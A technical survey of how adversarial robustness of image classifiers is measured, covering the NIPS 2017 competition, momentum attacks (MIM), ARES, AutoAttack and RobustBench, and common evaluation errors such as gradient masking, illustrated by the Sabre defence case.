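MIM became widely known by winning a large transfer test that Google Brain organised for the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. Researchers have since built standard benchmarks for both transfer and white-box attacks. The transfer benchmarks still include MIM, but AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks, has become the standard for white-box testing.

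### The NIPS 2017 competition

The competition had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images, then ran every defence on every altered image. An attack program received the image, the budget and, in the targeted track, the target label. It could not inspect or query the defences, so it had to rely on transfer.

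Kurakin and colleagues collected new images for the competition so that nobody could have tuned a program on them. They split the images into batches of 100 and randomly assigned each batch a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16. An attack had 500 seconds per batch, and the organisers clipped its output to the budget. Because the scores average over four budgets, they are not comparable with success rates measured only at a budget of 16.

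TsAIL, a Tsinghua University team that included Dong, won all three tracks, and both of its attacks used momentum. An entry's "worst score" is its worst result against any single opponent.

| Track | Entries | TsAIL's average score | TsAIL's worst score | Best baseline's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attacks | 91 | 78.2% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Targeted attacks | 65 | 40.2% | 0% | 20.0% |
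| Defences | 107 | 95.3% | 11.8% | 77.3% |

The untargeted entry used standard ten-step MIM with $\mu = 1$ on the combined logits of eight surrogate models, four of them adversarially trained. Its win therefore reflects a good choice of surrogates as well as momentum. The runner-up scored only 0.5 points less.

The targeted entry replaced the sign function. It divided each gradient by its standard deviation, added it to the accumulator, rounded the accumulator to whole numbers and limited the result to the range from −2 to 2:

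$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}\{x_t - \alpha \cdot \text{Clip}_{[-2,2]}(\text{round}(g_{t+1}))\}$$

The attack leaves a pixel value unchanged if its accumulated gradient is small and moves it two steps at once if the gradient is large. The team had seen no transfer in its targeted tests, so it aimed the attack at several popular public models. Its 40.2% result therefore probably depended on how many defences used those models.

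### What the average score hid

A defence's score was the share of altered images it classified correctly, averaged over all attacks:

$$\frac{1}{|A|\,N} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big]$$

Here $A$ is the set of attacks, $N$ is the number of images, and the bracket is 1 if the defence $d$ gives image $I_k$ its correct label $y_k$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. The published scores imply that 145 attacks counted towards this average, so failing completely against one of them lowered a defence's score by at most 0.7 points. TsAIL's defence led by 3.0 points, so it could have failed completely against four more attacks and still won.

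That defence was HGD, the denoiser that also appears in the 2026 transfer benchmark. TsAIL trained it on FGSM and I-FGSM examples, and judged the result by how closely the classifier's internal features matched those of the clean image. HGD worked well against most attacks, but one cut its accuracy to 11.8%. A real attacker would choose that attack, so for security the worst score matters more than the average. The 24th-placed defence was the best by that measure, with an average of 87.2% and a worst score of 53.6%.

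The attack rankings have the same problem. TsAIL's untargeted attack had the highest average but fooled the most resistant defence only 13.6% of the time, whereas the runner-up fooled every defence at least 34.1% of the time. A tester who does not know which defence the victim uses might reasonably prefer the runner-up.

The organisers also released 1,000 development images, which researchers who study transfer still often use under the name "ImageNet-compatible dataset". Zhao, Liu and Larson used them for their 300-step targeted attacks. The shared set makes papers easier to compare, but after years of reuse it is no longer fresh test data. The images may also be easier than average, because the organisers took the labels from a pretrained classifier and then checked them by hand.

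### ARES and its robustness curves

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) compared 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. They built the ARES library for this purpose. The 15 attacks comprise 12 methods, because FGSM, I-FGSM and MIM were each tested as both a white-box attack and a transfer attack. Some of the others query the target model and use either its output probabilities or only its chosen label. The researchers left out PGD because it usually performs much like I-FGSM.

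They objected to judging a model by its accuracy at one budget, and drew two curves instead. The first plots accuracy against the perturbation budget. For each image, a binary search finds the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. Suppose a classifier gets one of five images wrong from the start, and the attack needs budgets of 3, 5, 9 and 14 for the others. Accuracy is then 80% with no attack, 60% at a budget of 4, 40% at 8 and zero at 16.

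Binary search assumes an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one. FGSM's single step may overshoot and break this assumption, so the researchers first scanned a range of budgets and then refined the answer.

The second curve shows accuracy against the number of steps or queries at a fixed perturbation budget. If one model's accuracy reaches zero after ten steps and another's after a hundred, both have a final accuracy of zero, but the second model is harder to attack.

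Comparing two models at a single perturbation budget can be misleading because their accuracy curves can cross as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10, TRADES, a form of adversarial training, gave higher white-box accuracy than ordinary adversarial training with PGD at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), but lower accuracy at 0.15 (about 38/255).

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, so a lower number means a stronger attack. DIM is MIM with input diversity. The white-box attacks took 20 steps and the transfer attacks 10, with a step size of 0.15 times the budget.

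| Defence | White-box I-FGSM | White-box MIM | Transfer I-FGSM | Transfer MIM | Transfer DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-56) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 73.3% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 48.3% | 50.9% | 70.2% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| TRADES | 56.8% | 58.1% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepDefense (regularised training) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 59.4% | 58.8% |
| Convex (certified training) | 34.3% | 34.9% | 56.7% | 56.6% | 55.3% |
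| JPEG compression | 3.2% | 6.1% | 58.9% | 59.9% | 61.1% |
| RSE (random noise) | 23.5% | 25.1% | 60.0% | 59.8% | 60.2% |
| ADP (three varied networks) | 12.2% | 16.7% | 71.4% | 70.4% | 73.4% |

In the white-box tests, momentum made the attack slightly weaker. MIM left accuracy 0.6 to 4.5 points higher than I-FGSM did on all six models that at least one of the two attacks failed to break completely. One plausible reason is that, with $\mu = 1$, the accumulator changes direction slowly late in a 20-step run.

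More surprisingly, MIM transferred better than I-FGSM on only three models, tied on one and lost on four, never by more than 1.2 points. DIM beat MIM on four models and lost on four. On ImageNet, however, both MIM and DIM transferred better than I-FGSM, as in the original MIM experiments.

Dong and colleagues suggested that I-FGSM overfits the surrogate more on ImageNet because the images are much larger. But they also used an ordinary ResNet-152 as the surrogate for ImageNet and adversarially trained surrogates for CIFAR-10, because examples made on the other CIFAR-10 models rarely fooled TRADES or the PGD-trained model. The experiment cannot separate the effect of image size from that of the surrogate, so momentum may not help a tester whose surrogate is adversarially trained.

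### What ARES-Bench kept

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping team, extended the work to 55 ImageNet models, including transformers, and called the new version ARES-Bench. It kept the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget but dropped both the curve of accuracy against attack strength and the attacks that query the victim model.

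The researchers now used FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack as the white-box attacks and moved MIM to the transfer attacks, alongside DIM, TIM, VMI-FGSM and a Nesterov variant that also rescales the image. For transfer, they replaced the curves with heatmaps that show how attacks made on each surrogate model perform against each victim model. The main heatmaps use VMI-FGSM.

The budget curve was worth keeping because the ranking of models can change with the attack budget. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained against a budget of 16/255 had a robust accuracy of 41.0%, while another trained against 4/255 reached 46.7%. At 8/255, the model trained against 16/255 had the higher robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found that adversarially trained models with higher white-box robustness generally resisted transfer attacks better.

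### AutoAttack and its momentum term

Robust accuracy means accuracy against every permitted change, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explained in *RobustBench* (2020), an attack gives only an upper bound, because an image that is classified correctly under one attack may still be misclassified under a better one. An attack with a badly chosen step size or loss can therefore make a weak defence look strong.

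Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to make those choices. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which tries to produce any wrong label.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted loss, which tries the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image.
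3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a target label, again with nine targets.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's output scores but no gradients.

The gradient-based attacks take 100 steps per run, and Square Attack sends up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, so the suite reports the worst case for each image instead of an average.

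Auto-PGD adjusts its step size during the run, whereas MIM keeps it fixed. The first step is $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the range allowed for each pixel. In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the best image so far. Auto-PGD returns the best image it found, whereas MIM returns the last one.

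Auto-PGD also has a momentum term. For a budget under the maximum norm, its update is

$$z_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \eta_t \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big)$$

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + 0.75\,(z_{t+1} - x_t) + 0.25\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\big)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the current step size and $\Pi$ clips the image to the budget. The attack takes three quarters of an ordinary PGD step and adds a quarter of its previous move. MIM adds up the gradients themselves and then takes the sign of the total.

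This means Auto-PGD gives earlier steps much less weight than MIM does. If no clipping occurs, the newest step has a weight of 0.75, the one before it about 0.19 and the one before that about 0.05. In the two-pixel example, MIM raised the second pixel by 4.8 in three steps and I-FGSM raised it by 1.6. With the same fixed step, Auto-PGD's rule moves the pixel up 1.6, down 0.8 and up 1.0, a net rise of 1.8.

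The two kinds of momentum also have different purposes. Croce and Hein added theirs to preserve some of the previous direction while the steps are large, so that the white-box attack, which needs no surrogate model, searches more effectively. They did not design it to improve transfer, and AutoAttack's strength is not evidence for or against MIM's kind of momentum.

### Why the loss matters more than the optimiser

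The targeted loss in AutoAttack addresses a weakness that MIM shares with PGD. Both use the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which rounds to zero when a classifier is extremely confident. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of the classifier's answers.

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids the problem by dividing one difference between logits by another:

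$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{l_y - \max_{i \neq y} l_i}{l_{(1)} - l_{(3)}}$$

Here $l_{(1)}$ and $l_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct label has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 5, the loss is $-(10-8)/(10-5) = -0.4$. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the loss at −0.4, but raises the probability of the correct label from 88% to a value so close to 1 that the computer rounds it up. The formula needs at least three labels, and AutoAttack's targeted version needs four, so neither works on a classifier whose only labels are "safe" and "unsafe".

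Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on 43 models. The fixed-step version that performed best on most models used Auto-PGD's momentum rule and a step size of $\varepsilon/4$. The table shows the average robust accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | Cross-entropy loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, fixed step | 54.84% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered accuracy by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while changing the optimiser lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9. Someone using MIM as a white-box attack may therefore gain more from changing the loss than from changing the decay factor.

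For 48 of 49 models, the full AutoAttack suite gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 defence had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, which AutoAttack reduced to 26.9%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 69.6% on its own, so it would not have exposed this failure.

In the ARES results, MIM used alone overstated the robustness of two CIFAR-10 defences by at least five percentage points. It left the PGD-trained model with 50.9% accuracy and TRADES with 58.1%. At practically the same budget, the defences' original developers reported about 47.0% and 56.4%, and AutoAttack left 44.0% and 53.1%.

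### RobustBench

AutoAttack became the white-box standard largely through RobustBench, a public leaderboard that applies it to every entry. The maintainers run the tests themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

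A fixed suite of attacks works only if the defences do not disable it. Croce and colleagues therefore excluded models that have zero gradients in general, give random answers, or solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. These features often make gradients hard to use without making the model much harder to fool. The restriction makes the rankings more reliable but excludes families of defences from the leaderboard.

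Croce and colleagues criticised earlier benchmarks as well. The 2017 competition had a deadline, so it could capture only the best defences of that year. The first ARES benchmark left out some of the strongest attacks and defences. In a few cases, including TRADES and the PGD-trained model, its robustness figures were higher than those in the original papers.

The maintainers of RobustBench accept results from adaptive attacks, which a tester designs for one defence, as well as from AutoAttack. AutoAttack flags its own results when they may be unreliable. A separate column of the leaderboard records the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced. For a CIFAR-10 model from 2021 that once ranked first, AutoAttack gave an accuracy of 66.58%, and a supplementary attack lowered this to 66.56%.

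### Current records and what they cost

By July 2026 the highest robust accuracy on that leaderboard had risen to 75.28%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with standard models, which have no adversarial training. The table shows the most robust model in each category.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best standard model | Clean accuracy gap |
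|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.60% | 99.50% | 5.90 points |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ budget of 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% | 3.99 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 20.95 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% | 12.20 points |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training to suppress small variations in its internal features. However, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), from the same summer, ranks a different WideResNet-94-16, by Bartoldson and others, first on CIFAR-10. Bunzel noted that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the best published result.

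The gaps in the table overstate how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training, because the best standard models often have different architectures. A fairer comparison uses a standard model with the same architecture. Where Bunzel had an exact match, the average gap was 4.0 points for CIFAR-10 under the $L_2$ budget, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 for ImageNet and 14.0 for CIFAR-100.

The comparisons based on similar rather than identical architectures are less reliable. For the leading CIFAR-100 model, Bunzel gives a gap of 20.21 points, which implies that the standard counterpart reaches 95.34% accuracy. The study uses that figure for the same substitute architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. A standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, only 5.6 points more than the robust model.

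Even so, most of these models sacrifice some accuracy on ordinary images to resist small, deliberate changes. The leading CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies about a quarter of images under attack when perturbations are limited to half the size that transfer studies usually allow.

### Where recent papers use MIM

Recent work on robust models relies mainly on AutoAttack, often alongside PGD. The table lists the attacks used in six papers from 2025 and 2026.

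*LipShiFT* (2025) presents a transformer with certified robustness, and *EasyRobust* (2025) describes a toolkit for training robust models. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes a defence that changes a network's activations. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) deals with models trained on small, distilled datasets, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines whether robust models sort images as people do.

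| Paper | Attacks |
|---|---|
| *LipShiFT* | AutoAttack |
| *EasyRobust* | AutoAttack |
| *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* | Several, including AutoAttack, Jitter and VMI |
| *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* | FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, C&W, AutoAttack |
| *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* | Auto-PGD with two losses, Square Attack |
| *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* | PGD with 100 steps, AutoAttack |

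C&W is an attack by Carlini and Wagner that compares logits directly instead of using cross-entropy. VMI is a variance-tuned attack developed from MIM, so MIM's kind of momentum still appears in defence papers, but six papers are too few to show how common it is.

Even papers that use the same suite can apply it differently. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* omits FAB because it was ineffective against the models tested, and uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images. As a result, its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench, enough to change the order of two closely matched models.

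Researchers studying transfer attacks still use MIM as a baseline and as the framework for many newer attacks, as in the 2026 TransferAttack benchmark. AutoAttack cannot replace it in this role because three of its four attacks require the victim model's gradients and the fourth, Square Attack, requires the model's output scores.

In a white-box test, MIM works best as a supplement to AutoAttack. If the tester counts an image as robust only when it survives both, adding MIM can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it. MIM adds little computation because it takes only 10 or 20 steps per image, whereas AutoAttack takes 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries on an image that survives all its attacks. MIM usually lowers the measured accuracy only slightly, because attacks that follow similar gradients tend to fail on the same images.

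## Errors that distort a robustness test

A model is at least as weak as an attack finds it to be, so most mistakes in a robustness test make the model look stronger than it is. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) collected the common mistakes in a checklist, but warned testers not to follow it mechanically. A useless defence can pass every item, and some of the strongest defences of the time, such as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, did not pass them all.

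### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker while the model stays easy to fool. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels before the model classifies the image. The levels are 255/7, or about 36, apart. Values of 120 and 121 both become 109, so the derivative is zero and a white-box attack does not change the pixel. But a value of 128 becomes 146. An attacker with a budget of 8 can therefore change the classifier's input at this pixel by about 36, whereas without the defence the change could be at most 8.

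MIM and PGD take the sign of the gradient, so a very small gradient doesn't weaken them, but a gradient of exactly zero stops them. MIM's accumulator then stays at zero, and the attack returns the original image. A tester can detect this by counting how many brightness values changed.

The usual remedy is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and others introduced in 2018. The attack runs the real defence when it computes the model's output, but uses a smooth substitute when it computes the gradient. For rounding, the substitute can return its input unchanged, because a rounded value is close to the original.

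Masking can also arise by accident, in models that nobody designed to resist attack. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting images that often gave one label a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0 because of the computer's limited numerical precision. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss was then zero. A modified version of the DLR loss overcame the problem.

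Random defences also interfere with attacks because the gradient from one random draw may not suit the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws. Carlini and colleagues also advised testers to fix the randomness at one value and attack again. If the attack still fails, randomness is not the cause, and the attack itself is probably faulty.

### How a transfer attack exposes masking

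A transfer attack takes its gradients from a surrogate, so gradient masking in the victim cannot distort them. Suppose a white-box attack leaves the rounding defence with 90% accuracy, and MIM examples made on an undefended copy of the network leave it with 40%. A white-box attacker could have made the same examples, so the white-box attack missed adversarial examples, and the defence's true robust accuracy is at most 40%.

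Carlini and colleagues treat a transfer attack that beats the white-box attack as a sign of gradient masking. They recommend comparing the attacks image by image, since a white-box attack can have a higher overall success rate and still fail on many images where the transfer attack succeeds. The surrogate should resemble the defended model as closely as possible, and the same network without the defence is a good first choice. They also suggest trying an adversarially trained surrogate and attacking several surrogates together. MIM suits this test better than I-FGSM because, with normally trained surrogates, its adversarial examples usually transfer much better.

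The test can reveal gradient masking but cannot rule it out, since a transfer attack may do worse only because the surrogate was a poor match. In the 2026 transfer benchmark, MIM rarely fooled DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean the image. Yet *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Kassis and others that the robustness of such defences collapses once the tester computes the gradients correctly and samples enough random runs.

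Attacks that don't use the model's gradients are a second check. Some estimate the gradient from the model's output scores, while the Boundary Attack needs only the predicted label. These attacks should almost always do worse than a white-box attack, so if they do better, that is also evidence of gradient masking.

*Keep It Real* (2025) used several such checks on defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One defence, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that followed its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and BPDA, so it was masking its gradients. Against another, CRDR, the attack with the true gradients was the strongest or close to it, which suggests real robustness. At a budget of 16/255, however, a BPDA attack sometimes beat the true-gradient attack on CRDR as well. A tester should therefore compare the attacks at several budgets.

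### Attacks that find the same images

Running many attacks adds little to a robustness test if they all fail on the same images. Carlini and colleagues give the example of BIM (another name for I-FGSM) and PGD, which differ only in the random start. They advise running one of them and putting the remaining effort into a different kind of attack.

Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly. PGD and MIM each fool it on images 1 to 4, and a different attack fools it on images 4 to 7.

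| Attacks | Images fooled | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1–4 | 60% |
| MIM | 1–4 | 60% |
| Different attack | 4–7 | 60% |
| PGD and MIM | 1–4 | 60% |
| All three | 1–7 | 30% |

The last two rows count an image as robust only if it survives every attack. Write $c_a(x_k)$ for a score of 1 if the model still classifies image $x_k$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. This worst case per example is

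$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \min_a c_a(x_k)$$

and it can never exceed the accuracy under the strongest single attack, which here is 60%. In practice, Carlini and colleagues noted, the two figures are often very close, so the gap in this example is unusually wide.

Averaging accuracy over attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. If the tester adds a weak attack that fools the model on only one image, the average accuracy rises from 60% to 67.5%, although the model has not changed. Worst-case accuracy, the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack, stays at 30%. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, found this error in a published comparison of attacks and defences. The same comparison tested each defence with examples made on undefended models. This is a legitimate transfer test, but it does not measure how well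 a defence withstands direct attack.

The warning about BIM and PGD also applies to MIM in white-box tests. MIM follows the gradients of the same loss on the same model, so whatever masks those gradients stops all three attacks. The white-box ARES results for CIFAR-10 support this. MIM never lowered accuracy more than I-FGSM did, even on RSE, where averaging over steps might have helped against the random noise. But accuracy is an average over all images, so MIM may still have fooled some models on a few images that I-FGSM missed. A tester can check a given model by counting those images.

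This warning applies much less to transfer tests. When attacks built on Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4, MIM's success rate was 26 points higher than I-FGSM's, so for at least a quarter of the images, MIM succeeded and I-FGSM failed. A white-box PGD attack and a MIM attack from a surrogate model are therefore a better pair than PGD and MIM both run on the target model's gradients.

### Too few steps

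An attack that stops before it converges overstates the model's accuracy under attack. Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of one brightness level to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. They also point out that few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. MIM's usual ten steps are meant for transfer attacks and are too few for a white-box test of a defence.

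A tester can check whether an attack has converged by doubling the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the attack had not converged. With MIM, the tester should keep the step size fixed during this check. The tester should also measure success on the model that supplies the gradients, because the transfer rate can fall with more steps even when the attack has no bug.

### Testing with the attack used in training

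Adversarial training can make a model resist one attack by masking the gradients that attack uses. This happened when Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet model on one-step adversarial examples. An iterative attack still fooled the model almost every time. A model that resists its training attack far better than any other has probably adapted to that attack. Testing with attacks that use a different loss or source of gradients can reveal this problem. White-box MIM is too similar to PGD in these respects to be a good check on a model trained with PGD.

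### Errors without an attack

Errors on clean images distort the result in the opposite direction, because they make an attack look stronger. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of how well AI agents break image defences, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect of an "attack" that returns every image unchanged. The defended models had an average accuracy of only 85.8%, so counting every wrong label as a success would credit this attack with a 14.2% success rate.

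Counting images that the model misclassifies without any perturbation inflates an attack's success rate. A run with a perturbation budget of zero reveals this error, since any success at that budget comes from the model's own mistakes. To correct it, the tester can count only the images that the model first classified correctly, or report clean accuracy next to robust accuracy. If a defence refuses to classify images that look suspicious, the tester also needs to report the share of clean images it refuses.

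### Weak baselines and faulty code

A new defence looks impressive when compared with a badly run or already broken one. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found both kinds of comparison in the paper on Sabre, a defence that filters images before classifying them. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, Sabre's developers reported that adversarial training kept about 30% accuracy, whereas the established figure is about 90%. They replied that they had trained with a 7-step attack, while the published figure comes from training with 40 steps. That explains the gap, but it also means they compared Sabre with a weakened version of adversarial training.

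Their other baseline was ME-Net, a defence that researchers had broken two months after its publication. A baseline has this error if its figure differs from the best independent result, and using the independent result corrects it. If a defence was published with a figure of 99% and later attacks reduced it to 80%, the correct baseline is 80%.

Faulty attack code can also distort a test. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested 102 attacks on nine networks. They scored each attack's "optimality" by how close its curve of accuracy against perturbation budget came to the lowest curve from all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library but 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss, often caused these differences. Before testing a new defence, it is worth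 running the attack on a public model whose robust accuracy is known.

### Sanity checks

Several checks follow from the definition of an attack and need no knowledge of the defence.

| Check | Why it should hold |
|---|---|
| More steps do not raise the model's accuracy | The attack can keep the best image it has found so far |
| Many steps do at least as well as one | A single step is one of the options open to an iterative attack |
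| A larger budget does not raise accuracy | Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255 |
| Random noise does worse than a gradient attack | The gradient should supply useful information |
| Accuracy falls to chance at a very large budget | The attack can erase the picture |

The first two checks can fail for a harmless reason. An attack that returns its last image may fool the model at step 8 but no longer fool it at step 10. The tester should save the best image from each run, as the benchmark of Cinà and colleagues does.

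Failures of the other checks are harder to excuse. The ballot classifiers failed the third check because Auto-PGD did not improve steadily on one network as the budget grew.

The last check uses brightness values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.5. Every value can then move to 0.5, which turns any photograph into the same grey rectangle. The model must give all these rectangles the same label, so with ten equally common labels it gets at most 10% right. Any accuracy above that means the attack failed to find changes that are known to exist.

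### Adaptive attacks

Besides these checks, the tester needs adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, because a standard attack may fail against a new defence for reasons that nobody anticipated. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

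"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had been published with an adaptive evaluation. The defences were chosen for the variety of their ideas, before the results were known. In most cases the attacks cut accuracy to that of a model without the defence. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

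One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. With $k = 1$, the values (1.00, 0.99) become (1.00, 0). If a tiny change to the image turns them into (0.99, 1.00), the output jumps to (0, 1.00). The gradient describes only what happens before the jump, so it barely helps predict the effect of a realistic perturbation. An attacker can instead estimate the slope from the model's outputs at points further apart.

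Evaluations of other defences went wrong because of the loss they used. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Several evaluations had used losses without this property, so even a perfect optimiser, given any number of steps, could have raised the loss without fooling the model.

A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those the defences' developers had tried, and they needed no new techniques. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

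### The Sabre case

The Sabre defence was published in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. Its developers claimed that, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best attacks succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the previous best defence. Carlini noticed that the published results failed several sanity checks. Accuracy was higher after 100 steps of PGD than after one step of FGSM. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.40% under a 7-step attack. In one test with a budget of 0.5, Sabre still had 92.66% accuracy.

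The cause was a single line of code that wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA, which replaced the filter's gradient with that of a function that returns its input unchanged. The filter was already differentiable, so the replacement was unnecessary and made the gradient worse. With that line corrected, accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 5% in 7 steps and to 0% in 100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

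The developers released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each of them with a similarly small change. The first revision rounded the pixels with a function that was meant to have a usable gradient. For a scaled pixel value $u$, the code amounts to

$$r(u) = \lfloor u \rfloor + b - c\,u$$

where $b$ is 1 if the value should round up and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is a small positive constant. Between jumps the slope is $-c$, although the function rises overall. An attack that follows this gradient moves pixels away from the adversarial examples. Because PGD and MIM use only the sign, even a tiny $c$ sends each pixel a full step the wrong way, and momentum would only reinforce the error. Carlini applied BPDA to the rounding, this time where it was needed, and the attack succeeded every time on a CIFAR-10 model that he had trained with the developers' code.

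The second revision rounded the input to eight levels and made no attempt to provide a gradient, so PGD made no progress and the defence appeared to have 90% accuracy. Carlini removed the rounding while generating the adversarial examples and restored it for the final test, and accuracy fell to 0%. In the last revision, PGD raised accuracy to 100%. When he reversed the direction of the steps, accuracy fell to 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

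Sabre's developers said they had understood an "adaptive attack" to mean the best of several standard attacks for each image. That gives the worst case per example, which is useful but does not involve studying the defence. They also argued that accuracy rose under attack because Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise. This may be true of the filter, but the evaluation is still flawed, because an attacker can always submit the original image, so an attack that raises accuracy is worse than none. On the budget of 0.5, they accepted the theory but said that no particular attack is sure to find the necessary changes, which gives a tester reason to replace the attack.

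### Whether evaluations have improved

Recent papers give mixed evidence. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, wrote that robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations still lack rigour, but the studies they cite for this date from 2017 to 2020. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) credits public leaderboards with making results more reliable, after adaptive attacks had defeated more than 50 published defences. It predicts fewer independent re-evaluations of language models, because attacking them costs much more.

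Some developers now routinely report the worst case over adaptive attacks, which is better practice than reporting an average. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defence that distorts the scores an attacker sees, and its main result is for the more successful of two adaptive attacks. However, both attacks come from earlier papers, and one of them averages over randomness, which cannot remove the fixed distortion this defence adds. An attack that tried to estimate and correct for the distortion would be a harder test.

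The old mistake of testing defences with fixed attacks has also spread to neighbouring fields. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences against attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. These defences change the gradients that the attacks rely on, but their developers kept testing with attacks that did not adapt to the change, so some of the apparent privacy was an artefact of the test.

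### Automated evaluation

Software can already do the routine part of the work. Talluri, an independent researcher, built a tool with more than 50 attacks that checks a model for gradient masking before running the attacks that need more compute. He reports that 92% of the tool's masking alarms were correct. That figure does not count the masked models that the tool missed, which would matter more to a tester. Language models can also check a paper for warning signs. When Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and images of Sabre's results, it flagged the accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5 and the accuracy that rose under attack.

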